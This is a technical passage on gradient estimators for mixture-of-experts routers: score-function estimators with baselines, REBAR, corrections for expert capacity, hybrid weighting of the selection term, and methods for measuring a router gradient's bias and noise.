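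When fine-tuning an existing top-k model, it is safer to use a method that preserves the scale of the model's gate weights. DenseMixer leaves the forward pass unchanged, while ProbMoE changes which experts run but keeps their usual softmax weights. A frozen router is a low-compute baseline that any new estimator should beat.

### Routers without a hard choice

Some designs avoid the missing gradient by changing the layer. ReMoE gives expert $i$, with router logit $r_i$, the weight $\max(0, r_i)$ and runs it only if that weight is positive. The weight is zero at the point where an expert switches on or off, so the output is continuous there and ordinary backpropagation omits no gradient term. An expert with a negative logit still gets no gradient from the prediction loss on that token. The number of active experts also varies, so training needs an extra penalty to control it.

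SMEAR averages the experts' parameters, weighted by the router's probabilities, and runs the merged expert. The whole process is differentiable, and each input passes through only one expert. Merging the experts separately for every token would take a lot of computation, so SMEAR suits cases where many tokens can share one merged expert.

DirMoE splits routing into two parts. A set of yes-or-no choices determines which experts run, and a draw from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive weights that sum to one, determines how much each contributes. To pass gradients through the yes-or-no choices, DirMoE uses a two-option version of Gumbel-softmax, which brings back the relaxation's bias if the finished model uses hard 0-or-1 values for those choices.

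## Using unbiased estimators and limiting their variance

Straight-through methods estimate the effect of switching experts from the slope of the loss. The score-function estimator (REINFORCE) uses the value of the loss instead. It requires running only the selected experts, and its average equals the true selection term whatever the shape of the loss. But its variance can be so high that a biased gradient trains a better model.

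### The estimator for one expert

When a layer runs one expert, the selection term for router logit $r_j$ is the sum of $L_i\,\partial\pi_i/\partial r_j$ over all the experts. The derivative of $\pi_i$ equals $\pi_i$ times the derivative of $\log\pi_i$, so

$$\sum_i L_i\,\frac{\partial\pi_i}{\partial r_j}=\sum_i \pi_i\,L_i\,\frac{\partial\log\pi_i}{\partial r_j}=\mathbb{E}\left[L_I\,\frac{\partial\log\pi_I}{\partial r_j}\right],$$

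where $I$ is an expert drawn from the router's distribution. The layer can therefore draw one expert, measure the loss and multiply it by the derivative of the log-probability, which statisticians call the score. For a softmax router, the score is $1-\pi_j$ for the drawn expert's own logit and $-\pi_j$ for every other logit. If the layer has gate weights, ordinary backpropagation on the same draw supplies the weighting term.

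In the two-expert layer without a gate weight, the true gradient at $p=0.8$ is −0.032. When expert 2 runs, the loss is 0.16 and the estimate is $0.16\times0.2=0.032$. When expert 1 runs, the loss is 0.36 and the estimate is $0.36\times(-0.8)=-0.288$. The estimate's mean equals the true gradient, but its standard deviation is 0.128, and four draws out of five give the wrong sign. It takes 64 draws to put the average two standard errors from zero.

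The estimator also averages to the true gradient, 0.16, for the loss $3y^2-2y^3$, on which straight-through and ReinMax always return zero.

### Subtracting a baseline

The score-function estimate depends on the overall level of the loss, although the true gradient depends only on the difference between the experts' losses. Adding 2 to both losses leaves the true gradient at −0.032 but raises the estimate's standard deviation to 0.928 and the number of draws needed to 3,364. A language model's loss on a token can easily be that large.

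The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the loss. The score has mean zero, so any baseline that doesn't depend on the draw leaves the estimator's mean unchanged. With the expected loss of 0.2 as the baseline, the two estimates become −0.008 and −0.128. Both now have the right sign, the standard deviation falls to 0.048, and nine draws are enough.

A baseline of 0.32 would do better still, because both estimates would then be exactly −0.032 and the variance would be zero. But calculating that baseline requires both experts' losses, and with both losses, we could compute the gradient directly, without an estimator. A practical baseline has to be easier to compute, such as the average loss on other tokens or a small network's prediction of the loss.

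The average loss over many other tokens is a poor baseline when some tokens are much harder to predict than others. Suppose that a token's difficulty adds a random amount, with a standard deviation of 2, to the losses of both experts. With this baseline, the example needs about 2,500 draws instead of nine. Running each token twice, with two independent choices of expert, and using each loss as the baseline for the other cancels the difficulty exactly, and nine such pairs are enough.

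Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020), in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement*, recommend this kind of baseline for its simplicity. They tested it on an image autoencoder that makes 20 choices, each among ten options. With four samples per image, it lowered the logarithm of the gradient's variance from 13.81 to 7.06, so the variance fell by a factor of more than 800 if the logarithm is natural. In an expert layer, every extra route requires an extra pass through the rest of the network.

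### The estimator for a set of experts

For a layer that runs $k$ experts, the score is the derivative of $\log P_r(S)$, the log-probability of the whole set. Drawing without replacement can produce the same set in several orders, so $P_r(S)$ is a sum over all of them. For experts 1 and 2,

$$P_r(\{1,2\})=\pi_1\,\frac{\pi_2}{1-\pi_1}+\pi_2\,\frac{\pi_1}{1-\pi_2}.$$

In the four-expert layer this is the 0.66 found earlier, and the scores for the four logits are 0.13, 0.24, −0.29 and −0.08.

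Adding $\log\pi_1$ and $\log\pi_2$, as if the router had drawn each expert separately, would give scores of −0.09, 0.34, −0.20 and −0.05, and the one for expert 1 has the wrong sign. Expert 1's score would also average −0.20 over all draws instead of zero, so subtracting a baseline would change the mean of the gradient.

Six experts have 720 possible orders, and the 16 that Kimi K3 runs have about 21 trillion. Kool, van Hoof and Welling avoid listing them by using the Gumbel form of the draw. In the race described earlier, expert $i$ arrives at rate $w_i=e^{r_i}$, and the router draws the set $S$ if every expert in $S$ arrives before the first of the others. If $R$ is the sum of the others' rates, then

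$$P_r(S)=\int_0^1\prod_{i\in S}\left(1-u^{\,w_i/R}\right)du.$$

A computer can evaluate this single integral numerically for any $k$.

ProbMoE's sampling rule has a much simpler score, which is $1-m_j$ for a selected expert and $-m_j$ for an unselected one. ProbMoE already computes the marginal $m_j$, so an unbiased estimate of its selection term would need almost no extra computation, although it would be noisier.

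Kool, van Hoof and Welling use sampling without replacement to draw several different alternatives for a single choice, then run each one separately and compare the losses. They weight each alternative by the probability that it was drawn first, given the set that was drawn. An expert layer, in contrast, adds the outputs of its $k$ experts and gets only one loss. Sampling without replacement avoids duplicate runs, so in a layer with two experts, two runs cover both and give the exact gradient. On the autoencoder with 20 choices, duplicates almost never occur, and the log-variance of 7.05 was nearly the same as with independent draws. On a smaller autoencoder with 100 possible combinations, the log-variance fell from 6.65 with independent draws to 6.29. Independent draws from a confident router often repeat, so it should gain more from avoiding duplicates than an undecided one.

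### Control variates and REBAR

A baseline is the simplest control variate. If $h$ is the noisy estimate and $g$ is the control variate, the general form that Wang and Bui give is

$$h-\eta\,\big(g-\mathbb{E}[g]\big).$$

The best coefficient $\eta$ is the covariance of $h$ and $g$ divided by the variance of $g$. It leaves a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the original variance, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $h$ and $g$. A correlation of 0.9 therefore reduces the number of draws needed to reach a given variance about fivefold.

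For a baseline, $g$ is the score, its average is zero, and $\eta$ is $b$. With two experts, $h$ and $g$ each take only two values, so they are perfectly correlated, and a baseline of 0.32 removes all the variance in the example. With hundreds of experts, the correlation is weaker, so a constant baseline leaves more variance.

REBAR, which Tucker and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses a control variate that changes with the draw. Let $D$ be the hard choice and $S$ the Gumbel-softmax weights from the same noise. Let $\tilde S$ be the weights from fresh noise that leads to the same choice $D$. The estimator is

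$$\big[f(D)-\eta f(\tilde S)\big]\,\nabla\log P(D)+\eta\,\nabla f(S)-\eta\,\nabla f(\tilde S).$$

At a low temperature, the blend weighted by $\tilde S$ is close to the hard choice, so $f(\tilde S)$ is close to $f(D)$ and the subtraction cancels most of the noise in the estimate. The last two terms restore the estimate's mean exactly, because two ways of differentiating the blend's expected loss have the same mean. Differentiating through the noise directly gives $\nabla f(S)$, while drawing $D$ first and the noise afterwards gives $f(\tilde S)\nabla\log P(D)+\nabla f(\tilde S)$.

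REBAR is therefore unbiased at every temperature and for every fixed $\eta$, so both can be tuned to reduce variance. The derivative of $f(\tilde S)$ must be taken through the formula that generates the fresh noise. The public implementations of Gumbel-Rao skip this step, but skipping it in REBAR would introduce a bias.

REBAR takes a lot of compute in a sparse expert layer because $f(S)$ and $f(\tilde S)$ are both losses computed from a blend of all the experts' outputs. Each update therefore needs two dense forward passes in addition to the sparse one.

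### Noise from other layers and tokens

Gong and colleagues extend the estimator to a model with $M$ routed layers. Write $\theta_l$ for the parameters of the router in layer $l$ and $S_n$ for the set that layer $n$ draws. The gradient is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(L-b)\sum_{n=l}^{M}\nabla_{\theta_l}\log P(S_n)+\nabla_{\theta_l}L\right].$$

The sum includes the later layers because a change in one router alters the inputs to the routers after it. A single forward pass with one draw in each layer gives an unbiased estimate for the whole model. But every score is multiplied by the same loss, which also varies with the draws in all the other layers.

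The noise grows with the number of routing choices. If the total loss is the sum of the losses of $M$ independent copies of the two-expert layer, and the expected total is the baseline, one copy needs nine draws and each additional copy adds four. A model with 24 such layers needs 101 draws. If a single score covers an answer of 1,000 tokens, as in reward-based post-training, the model makes 24,000 routing choices and needs about 96,000 draws.

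Ordinary language-model training has a separate loss for every token, so it can multiply a token's score by that token's loss alone. This removes a lot of noise but reintroduces some bias, because a token's route affects the predictions for later tokens through the attention layers. Large batches also reduce noise.

### Full experts and forced balance

The formulas above assume that the layer runs the experts the router drew. Hardware limits often break this assumption. Many training systems reserve a fixed amount of memory for each expert, known as its capacity, and drop tokens at random from any expert that receives too many. A dropped token skips the layer. Other systems reassign tokens until every expert has an equal share. In both cases, the experts that run no longer follow the router's distribution, and an estimator that ignores this is biased.

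If eight of ten tokens in the two-expert layer at $p=0.8$ draw expert 2 and two draw expert 1, but each expert has room for only five, the system drops three of expert 2's tokens. Averaging the estimates over the remaining seven gives −0.059 instead of the true gradient, −0.032. If both losses are higher by 2, the average is −0.231, more than seven times the true gradient. Without a baseline, every draw lowers the logit of the expert that ran, in proportion to the loss. Dropping tokens removes some of these downward pushes from the overfull expert, so the error shifts routing further towards it.

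*Unbiased Gradient Estimation with Balanced Assignments for Mixtures of Experts* (Kool, Maddison and Mnih, 2021) corrects for both practices. When the system drops tokens, the method multiplies each surviving token's estimate by the number of tokens that drew its expert, divided by the number the expert kept. In the example, expert 2's five surviving tokens each get a weight of 8/5. Dividing the weighted sum by ten, the total number of tokens, gives −0.032 again, with or without the extra 2 in the loss.

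When the system forces a balance, an importance weight of $\pi_i/q_i$ corrects the bias, where $q_i$ is the probability that the balancing procedure sends the token to expert $i$. If it sends half of the tokens to each expert, the unweighted average is −0.128, four times the correct value of −0.032. Weights of 1.6 for expert 2 and 0.4 for expert 1 remove the error. If the procedure rarely sends tokens to an expert with a high router probability, that expert's weight becomes very large and adds variance.

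Kool, Maddison and Mnih's balanced sampler adds Gumbel noise to every token's logits, then finds the assignment with the highest total score among those that respect every expert's capacity. Computing $q_i$ exactly for this sampler takes too long. But the probability for one token can be computed once the noise of all the other tokens is fixed, and they prove that using this conditional probability in place of $q_i$ keeps the gradient unbiased.

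They tested the estimators on 100 points from a function consisting of two straight lines with a jump between them. The model had two linear experts and a router, and it could fit the data perfectly, but only by sending about three quarters of the points to one expert. They ran each setting ten times and counted a run as successful if its mean squared error fell below 0.02, twice the variance of the noise in the data.

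The dropping method with its correction did as well as sampling without a capacity limit, and both solved the task at a noise scale of 1 or more. The balanced sampler succeeded only at large noise scales, where the choice of expert is close to uniform and the importance weights stay small. Kool, Maddison and Mnih had expected it to do at least as well as dropping because it uses every token, but the extra variance from the weights cancelled that advantage.

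They also trained the model in the conventional way, with a gate weight and no score-function term. This gated training succeeded only with balanced sampling, importance weights, little noise and a load-balancing penalty of the right size. The score-function estimator worked with and without the penalty, but every method failed with a penalty of 0.1, because the correct solution is unbalanced.

The failure of gated training shows that ignoring capacity can ruin a router, but the same may not happen in a language model. Kool, Maddison and Mnih point out that large models have trained successfully for years with gate weights and no importance weights. Large models also have many experts that can do similar work, so a poor assignment harms them less than it harms a model with two straight lines.

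### Reinforcement-learned routing in 2022

Researchers had proposed training routers with REINFORCE in the early 2010s. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) applied the method to large language models in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*. They treated each router as a policy whose action is the choice of an expert, and rewarded it according to the probability the model assigned to the correct next token. They compared this method with a gated router that rebalances its assignments and with routing by a fixed hash of the token's identity. The models had up to 512 experts and a base size of up to 1.3 billion parameters, and each was trained on 130 billion tokens.

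Sampling experts from the router's distribution, which the theory requires, made the larger models substantially worse. Clark and colleagues suggest that useless exploratory choices also caused bad updates to the rest of the network. One of their alternatives always ran the top-scoring expert but kept the REINFORCE formula, which makes the gradient estimate biased. In the two-expert layer at $p=0.8$, it would always run expert 2, a learned baseline would converge to that expert's loss of 0.16, and the gradient estimate would then be zero regardless of expert 1's loss.

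Their best version combined a learned baseline with a term that concentrates the router's probability on a few experts. It gave the policy gradient a weight of only 0.01, against 1 for load balancing. It came close to the gated router in small models but fell behind in larger ones, although it stayed ahead of the hash. It was also sensitive to tuning. With 512 experts and a base size of 55 million parameters, well-tuned runs matched the gated router, while badly tuned ones did worse than the hash, whose routing is not learned.

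Clark and colleagues also extrapolated to the base model size at which adding experts would stop helping. They estimated 937 billion parameters for the gated router, 85 billion for the reinforcement-learned router and 83 billion for the hash router. These sizes are far larger than those of the models they trained, but, like the measured losses, they indicate that the advantage of reinforcement-learned routing shrinks as models grow.

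### Scaling down the selection term

Gong and colleagues keep the score-function estimate but multiply it by a coefficient $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat g=\lambda\,(L-b)\,\nabla\log P_r(S)+\nabla L.$$

The first part estimates the selection term and the second part estimates the weighting term. For the sampled-routing objective, this hybrid gradient has a bias of $-(1-\lambda)$ times the selection term. It is therefore unbiased at $\lambda=1$, and at $\lambda=0$ it is the conventional gradient of a layer that samples its experts. The baseline $b$ is the average loss of the other examples in the batch. In code, the method adds $\lambda\,\text{stop}(L-b)\log P_r(S)$ to the ordinary loss, where "stop" blocks the derivative as before.

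In the two-expert layer with a gate weight, $\lambda$ determines where the router settles:

$$p=\frac{1.2\,(1+\lambda)}{2+\lambda}.$$

This gives $p=0.6$ at $\lambda=0$ and the correct $p=0.8$ at $\lambda=1$. Setting $\lambda=0.1$ moves $p$ only to 0.63 but achieves about a quarter of the possible improvement in the sampled loss.

Gong and colleagues prove a convergence bound for a model with one routed layer. After $T$ training steps with a suitable step size, the average squared length of the true gradient is at most

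$$\frac{C+2\lambda^2\sigma^2}{\sqrt T}+3(1-\lambda)^2R^2.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ limits the variance of the selection estimate, $R$ limits the size of the selection term itself, and $C$ depends on the starting loss and the noise in the weighting term. Longer training shrinks the first fraction towards zero. It does nothing to the second part, which is the bias floor and disappears only at $\lambda=1$. The bound is lowest at

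$$\lambda^\star=\frac{3R^2}{3R^2+2\sigma^2/\sqrt T}.$$

The best $\lambda$ under this formula is therefore smaller when the selection estimate is noisier and larger when the run is longer. For a run of 25,000 steps, the formula gives $\lambda^\star=0.1$ when $\sigma^2$ is about 2,100 times $R^2$. Because the formula minimises an upper limit rather than the loss itself, it is more useful for showing the direction of the trade-off than for setting $\lambda$. Gong and colleagues suggest watching the first few steps of training and cutting $\lambda$ tenfold whenever the selection part of the gradient overwhelms the weighting part.

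They tested the method on a synthetic regression task. Each target is a weighted sum of three vectors from a pool of 64 to 512, and the router has to learn which three. They then trained small language models from scratch on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. These models had one or two expert layers that ran three experts per token. The table gives the percentage of regression cases in which the router ranked the right vector first, and the perplexity of the language models, where lower is better.

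| Method | Regression, 64 vectors | Regression, 512 vectors | One layer, 8 experts | One layer, 128 experts | Two layers, 64 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic top-k | 89.0 | 0.6 | 86.33 | 85.82 | 69.21 |
| Gaussian noise | 80.8 | 1.0 | 85.29 | 83.26 | 66.14 |
| Default MoE | 80.1 | 41.4 | 87.52 | 84.94 | 67.76 |
| SparseMixer | 86.6 | 27.0 | 87.87 | 86.05 | 69.95 |
| Sampling, $\lambda=0$ | 89.9 | 11.9 | 84.80 | 74.39 | 59.67 |
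| Hybrid, best $\lambda$ | 91.0 | 47.6 | 84.12 | 71.84 | 58.65 |

The selection term helped most in the regression experiments. With 512 vectors, adding it to a sampling router raised the accuracy from 11.9 to 47.6 per cent, but the router's outputs were still poor. If the reported errors are averages over the 128 coordinates, which fits the scores of the routers that chose almost at random, always outputting zero would have given a slightly lower error than the best method.

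In the language models, the gain from the selection term grew with the number of experts. For three experts chosen from 128, Gong and colleagues report that the best $\lambda$ beat $\lambda=0$ by 2.0 points of perplexity (2.55 in their detailed results) and the unbiased rule, $\lambda=1$, by 7.0. The unbiased gradient therefore trained a clearly worse model than the gradient without the selection term.

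Most of the improvement over deterministic routing came from sampling. With 128 experts, sampling alone lowered the perplexity by 11.4 points, and the selection term lowered it by another 2.55. In contrast, sampling made the perplexity slightly worse in Li and colleagues' 100-million-parameter model and substantially harmed Clark and colleagues' larger models. The hybrid method also had one more setting to tune than the sampling baseline, with four values of $\lambda$ tried in each case, which may account for part of the smaller gains.

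Gong and colleagues also trained a small network to choose three documents from 32 for a frozen three-billion-parameter language model to read. With the hybrid gradient, the system answered 36.9 per cent of questions correctly on one benchmark, compared with 35.4 per cent at $\lambda=0$. The language model was much bigger than in the WikiText test, but the small network still had only one selection to learn for each question.

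Scale is the main reason for caution. The WikiText models used roughly 3.6 million parameters per token, compared with 49 billion in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and none had more than two expert layers. The selection term helped less with two layers than with one at every number of experts that Gong and colleagues tried with both depths. Noise building up across layers would produce this pattern, although the two-layer models also already had lower perplexities and so had less room to improve. In a full training run, the extra noise from dozens of layers would favour a smaller $\lambda$, but the much larger batches would favour a larger one.

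## Measuring the bias of a router gradient

The best weight for the selection term depends on how much bias a smaller weight leaves and how much noise a larger one adds. Gong and colleagues found the best weight by training with several values and comparing the results. Measuring the bias and noise directly takes more work, but it can explain why one estimator trains a better model than another.

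### Setting up the comparison

Bias depends on the parameters and the objective, so a measurement starts by fixing both. The developer saves a checkpoint and uses the same batch of tokens for every draw, because differences between batches would add to the variance of the gradient estimates. The developer also turns off dropout and any other randomness unrelated to routing.

The measured bias of a router gradient can depend on the choice of objective. In the gated two-expert layer at $p=0.8$, Default MoE gives a gradient of +0.064, which exactly matches the gradient of the deterministic-routing objective but differs by 0.064 from that of the sampled-routing objective.

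The developer then needs a reference gradient for the chosen objective that includes both the selection term and the weighting term. They run the estimator many times on the same batch, with fresh routing noise each time, and compare the average with the reference. The test should use the actual training code, because a method's published formula and its algorithms can have different biases, as ProbMoE's do. Measuring the score-function estimator first helps check the setup, because its bias should be zero if the setup is correct.

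The comparison should use the gradient with respect to the router's weights, summed over the batch, because training updates those weights. Errors on individual tokens may cancel in this sum.

Bias needs to be measured at more than one checkpoint because it can vary with the model's parameters. In the gated layer, SparseMixer is exact for the sampled objective at $d=-1$ but not at $p=0.8$. Wang and Bui measured their estimators at every fifth epoch from 0 to 50. All of their checkpoints came from a model trained with ReinMax, so they compared the estimators only at parameters that ReinMax reaches.

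### Direction, size and variance

Let $\mu$ be the estimator's mean, $g$ the true gradient and $V$ the variance of one draw, added up over all the parameters. Three numbers then describe the estimator:

$$c=\frac{\mu\cdot g}{\|\mu\|\,\|g\|},\qquad s=\frac{\mu\cdot g}{\|g\|^2},\qquad \nu=\frac{V}{\|\mu\|^2}.$$

The cosine similarity $c$ is 1 if the mean points in the right direction. The coefficient $s$ is 1 if the mean also has the right length in that direction. The noise scale $\nu$ compares the variance with the squared length of the mean.

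*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports $c$ and $\nu$ separately for two methods of training models from rewards. It leaves out the gradient's overall length because popular optimisers such as AdamW and Muon largely ignore it.

Many researchers report bias as the cosine distance, $1-c$, which does not change if the estimator is multiplied by a positive constant. Wei and colleagues describe a model that answers the same prompt $G$ times and uses the average reward of all $G$ answers as the baseline. The mean gradient is then $(1-1/G)\,g$, which is too short even though its cosine distance from $g$ is zero. Similarly, an expert layer that sent each token along two routes and used the average of both losses as the baseline would halve the selection term.

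An error of this kind can matter even with AdamW, because the router's gradient is a sum of several terms. Halving only the selection term changes the direction of its sum with the weighting term. If an estimator makes the whole prediction gradient three times too large, a load-balancing penalty has only a third of its intended influence. In the ungated two-expert layer at $d=-1$, straight-through has $c=1$ but $s=3.3$. At $p=0.8$ it has $c=-1$ and $s=-2$.

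The cosine and the noise scale together show how an estimator will do at different batch sizes. Wei and colleagues derive that the average of $B$ independent draws has an expected cosine with the true gradient of about

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

They tested this formula on two simulated control tasks, a swinging pendulum and a running robot. They measured $c$ and $\nu$ once, with batches of 65,536 runs, then used them to predict the cosines at six smaller batch sizes. The median error was 0.015 for the pendulum and 0.003 for the robot.

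Suppose a biased router estimator has $c=0.9$ and $\nu=100$, and an unbiased one has $\nu=10{,}000$. According to the formula, the biased estimator points closer to the true gradient until the average includes about 42,000 draws, after which the unbiased one points closer.

### Noise that looks like bias

The expected squared distance between an average of $M$ draws and the true gradient is the squared bias plus $V/M$, where $V$ is the variance of a single draw summed over the logits. With few draws, the length of the measured error therefore overstates the bias. Suppose an unbiased estimator covers 384 logits, and on each logit the true gradient has size 0.032 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.128. The average of 57 draws typically misses the true gradient by about 0.33, more than half of the true gradient's length of 0.63. After 5,700 draws, the typical error is 0.033.

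To correct for this, the developer can split the draws into two independent halves, calculate each half's error vector and take the dot product of the two. The noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other, so this product averages to the squared bias. The product will sometimes be negative when the bias is small. If the reference is also an average of random draws, each half needs its own independent reference.

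Noise also lowers the measured cosine, so even an unbiased estimator can appear to point in the wrong direction if it is averaged over too few draws. An unbiased estimator with noise scale $\nu$ needs about $49\nu$ draws for an expected cosine of 0.99. For the hardest control task, Wei and colleagues measured a noise scale of about 4,000 for the method without a learned baseline, which would require about 200,000 draws. They used about two million for their reference gradient.

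### Exact enumeration

The most reliable reference is the exact gradient, computed by running every possible set of experts and summing their contributions. Zhao and colleagues did this for ProbMoE in a synthetic layer that chooses five of ten experts, which gives 252 possible sets. They simulated ten tokens, drew 10,000 samples from each estimator and repeated the test with ten random seeds. The table gives their results as cosine distances, where lower is better. The last column is the difference between the two methods divided by its standard error, assuming the spreads are standard deviations over independent seeds.

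| | ProbMoE | DenseMixer | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.0702 ± 0.0426 | 0.1052 ± 0.0839 | 1.2 |
| Variance | 0.0076 ± 0.0110 | 0.0201 ± 0.0427 | 0.9 |
| Error | 0.0967 ± 0.0659 | 0.1349 ± 0.0995 | 1.0 |

The bias figures correspond to angles of about 22 degrees for ProbMoE and 27 degrees for DenseMixer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that ProbMoE is consistently better on all three measures. Its averages are better, but differences of about one standard error could easily arise by chance. The three measures also come from the same runs, so they aren't independent evidence. If the spreads are already standard errors, the evidence is weaker still, because the difference in bias is then only 0.4 standard errors.

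With this much scatter, the developer would need about 29 seeds for the difference in bias to reach two standard errors. Fewer might be enough if both methods were tested on the same simulated layer for each seed, because the developer could then analyse the difference seed by seed. More draws per seed would not help much, since most of the spread probably comes from differences between the simulated layers.

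The choice of objective may also put DenseMixer at a disadvantage. The exact gradient over 252 sets is for a sampled-routing objective, while DenseMixer normally uses deterministic top-k routing. Its ordinary gradient would not vary between draws on a fixed batch, so the nonzero variance in the table suggests that Zhao and colleagues applied its backward pass to sampled sets. The test therefore compares the two gradient formulas under random routing and provides little evidence about DenseMixer's accuracy in its usual setting. It also doesn't measure errors in gradient magnitude, because all the measures are cosine distances.

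Wang and Bui enumerated all 4,096 combinations of choices for each image in a trained network, their smallest autoencoder. At every checkpoint, they averaged 1,024 gradient estimates on a fixed batch of 100 images and calculated the cosine between that average and the exact gradient. ReinMax came out as the least biased of the three ReinMax-style estimators, even though it was the noisiest. Noise left in the average probably doesn't explain this result, because it would normally lower the cosine of the noisiest estimator most.

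Exact router gradients on real data can be computed for some single layers, although Zhao and colleagues call them intractable. They are intractable for a whole modern model, where even one layer that runs eight of 128 experts has 1.4 trillion possible sets. But the one-billion-parameter model described earlier runs two of 27 experts, which gives only 351 possible pairs per layer. In its last expert layer, one token's choice of experts cannot affect the prediction for another token, because no attention layer follows. A program could run each of the 27 experts once per token, combine their outputs into the 351 pairs and pass each result through the output layer. This would give the exact gradient for that layer's router on real text, under sampled routing.

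### A long average on one layer

When a layer has too many expert sets to enumerate, the average of many score-function estimates can serve as the reference. The developer samples experts in one layer and holds the choices in the other layers fixed. This removes the noise that random choices in those layers would add, and subtracting a baseline reduces the noise further.

Holding the other choices fixed leaves out part of the gradient, namely the terms for later layers in Gong and colleagues' formula.

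A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an ungated layer chooses between experts 1 and 2, and a later layer chooses between experts A and B. The table gives the loss for each combination.

| | First layer runs expert 1 | First layer runs expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Later layer runs expert A | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Later layer runs expert B | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If the later router works well, it picks expert A after expert 1 and expert B after expert 2. Switching from expert 1 to expert 2 then lowers the loss from 0.2 to 0.1. But if the developer fixes the later choice at expert A, the same switch raises the loss from 0.2 to 0.5. When expert 2 has a probability of 0.8, fixing the later choice makes the reference gradient +0.048 instead of the correct −0.016.

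Jin and colleagues prove that training on recorded routes can give a different gradient from training on the routes the router would choose now. Their proof does not establish how large the difference is in a real model.

It is better to fix the later routers' parameters and random noise, and recompute their expert choices for each draw. The reference then includes how a different expert in one layer changes the choices in later layers. It still omits the effect of small changes in the gate weights on later choices, which backpropagation cannot capture. The layer's inputs also depend on the choices in earlier layers, so the developer should repeat the measurement with several draws of those choices. The last expert layer has no later routers, so only the earlier choices matter there.

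### Nudging the router

A perturbation test needs neither a list of sets nor their log-probabilities. It moves the parameters $\theta$ a small distance $\epsilon$ along a direction $\delta$, measures the loss $J$, and then does the same in the opposite direction:

$$\frac{J(\theta+\epsilon\delta)-J(\theta-\epsilon\delta)}{2\epsilon}\approx\delta\cdot g.$$

If $\delta$ is the estimator's average gradient, a positive result means $\delta$ makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the true gradient. A small enough gradient descent step using $\delta$ will then lower the loss.

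Serhii Havrylov and Ivan Titov used this test in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*. One network describes an image with up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000, and a second network has to find that image among 128. They trained the first network with straight-through Gumbel-softmax, and after 400 updates the angle was below 90 degrees more than 99 per cent of the time. They cite a 1973 result by Polyak and Tsypkin that methods with this property can still converge to a point where the true gradient is zero, under certain assumptions about the learning rate.

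This is a weak requirement, since an angle of 89 degrees would meet it. So would straight-through at $d=-1$, although its gradient is more than three times too large. Calculating the cosine also requires the length of the true gradient, which can't be measured along a single direction. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues point out that a full gradient takes two evaluations of the loss for every parameter. For a router that turns a vector of 2,048 numbers into 128 logits, that is more than half a million evaluations, before any repeats to reduce noise.

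Havrylov and Titov suggest using the same Gumbel noise for both measurements of the loss. In the ungated two-expert layer at $p=0.8$ with $\epsilon=0.1$, only about 3 per cent of draws then change expert between the two measurements, and the rest cancel exactly. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of the true gradient takes about 480 pairs of measurements with shared noise and about 5,000 with separate noise.

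Quera-Bofarull and colleagues note that a large step size makes the approximation inaccurate, while a very small one causes rounding errors. With hard choices, a small step also changes the expert in very few draws, which makes the result noisier. In this example, reducing the step size $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the variance ten times as large, even with shared noise.

Perturbation also works for the deterministic-routing objective, where the score-function estimator does not apply because there are no random choices. The developer nudges the router and measures the average loss over many tokens, some of which cross a tie and change experts. The measurement includes the effect of these changes, which conventional gradients miss. In the earlier example with evenly spread logit differences, it would give about −0.171, while the conventional gradients average +0.004. The batch has to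 be large because, with a step of 0.001 in each direction, only about one token in a thousand changes expert.

### The evidence from full-size models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a measurement of router gradient bias in a full-size language model. *Intern-S1-Pro* says only that the straight-through gradient gives the router consistent feedback throughout training. This does not rule out bias, because a router can receive a gradient at every step and still be updated in the wrong direction.

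*When Are Experts Misrouted?* provides the closest evidence, by measuring the quality of routes in trained models. It takes solutions that the model got right and compares the router's usual choice with 32 sampled alternatives, scoring each route by the probability it gives to the next token of the solution. In the last layer of Qwen3-30B, on hard mathematics problems, the usual route did about as well as the best alternative on the 79 per cent of tokens that were easy to predict. On the hardest 7 per cent, the usual route gave the right token an average probability of 40.2 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent for the best route tested. The usual route was the best of the 33 on only 0.8 per cent of these hardest tokens, while a random pick would be best on 3 per cent.

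This shows that better routes often exist, but not that the router's gradient was biased. The best of 33 routes will usually look better than any one route chosen in advance. The selection term depends on how a route compares with the average, but *When Are Experts Misrouted?* reports the gap to the best route. A single-matrix router also can't pick the best experts for every token, even if it was trained with a perfect gradient.

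The study then retrained only the last router to prefer sampled routes with lower loss. The model became slightly more likely to solve competition problems within a given number of attempts, but the gap between the usual route and the best one on the hardest tokens widened from 19.2 to 20.5 percentage points. A router can therefore improve without narrowing this gap, so the gap is a poor substitute for measuring bias.

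The same experiment could provide such a measurement with little extra work, because it already produces 32 random sets of experts for each token and the loss for each set. Subtracting the average of the other 31 losses from each loss, then multiplying the result by the derivative of the set's log-probability, would give an unbiased estimate of the selection term. The developer could then average the estimates over many tokens and compare the result with the gradient from conventional training. The experiment samples only from the 32 highest-ranked experts, so the comparison would apply to an objective restricted to those experts.

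### How many draws are enough

The number of draws depends on the size of the bias and the scatter of both estimators. If the means differ by $\Delta$ and the standard deviations are $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, then putting the difference at $z$ standard errors takes

$$n=\frac{z^2(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

independent draws of each. In the ungated two-expert layer at $p=0.8$, straight-through averages +0.064 and the score-function estimator averages −0.032, a difference of 0.096. Both have a standard deviation of 0.128. For four standard errors, the formula gives

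$$n=\frac{16\times2\times0.128^2}{0.096^2}\approx57.$$

The threshold is four standard errors because a router has many logits. If a developer tested 384 of them separately at two standard errors, about 17 would appear biased by chance alone. At four standard errors, even one false alarm would be unlikely.

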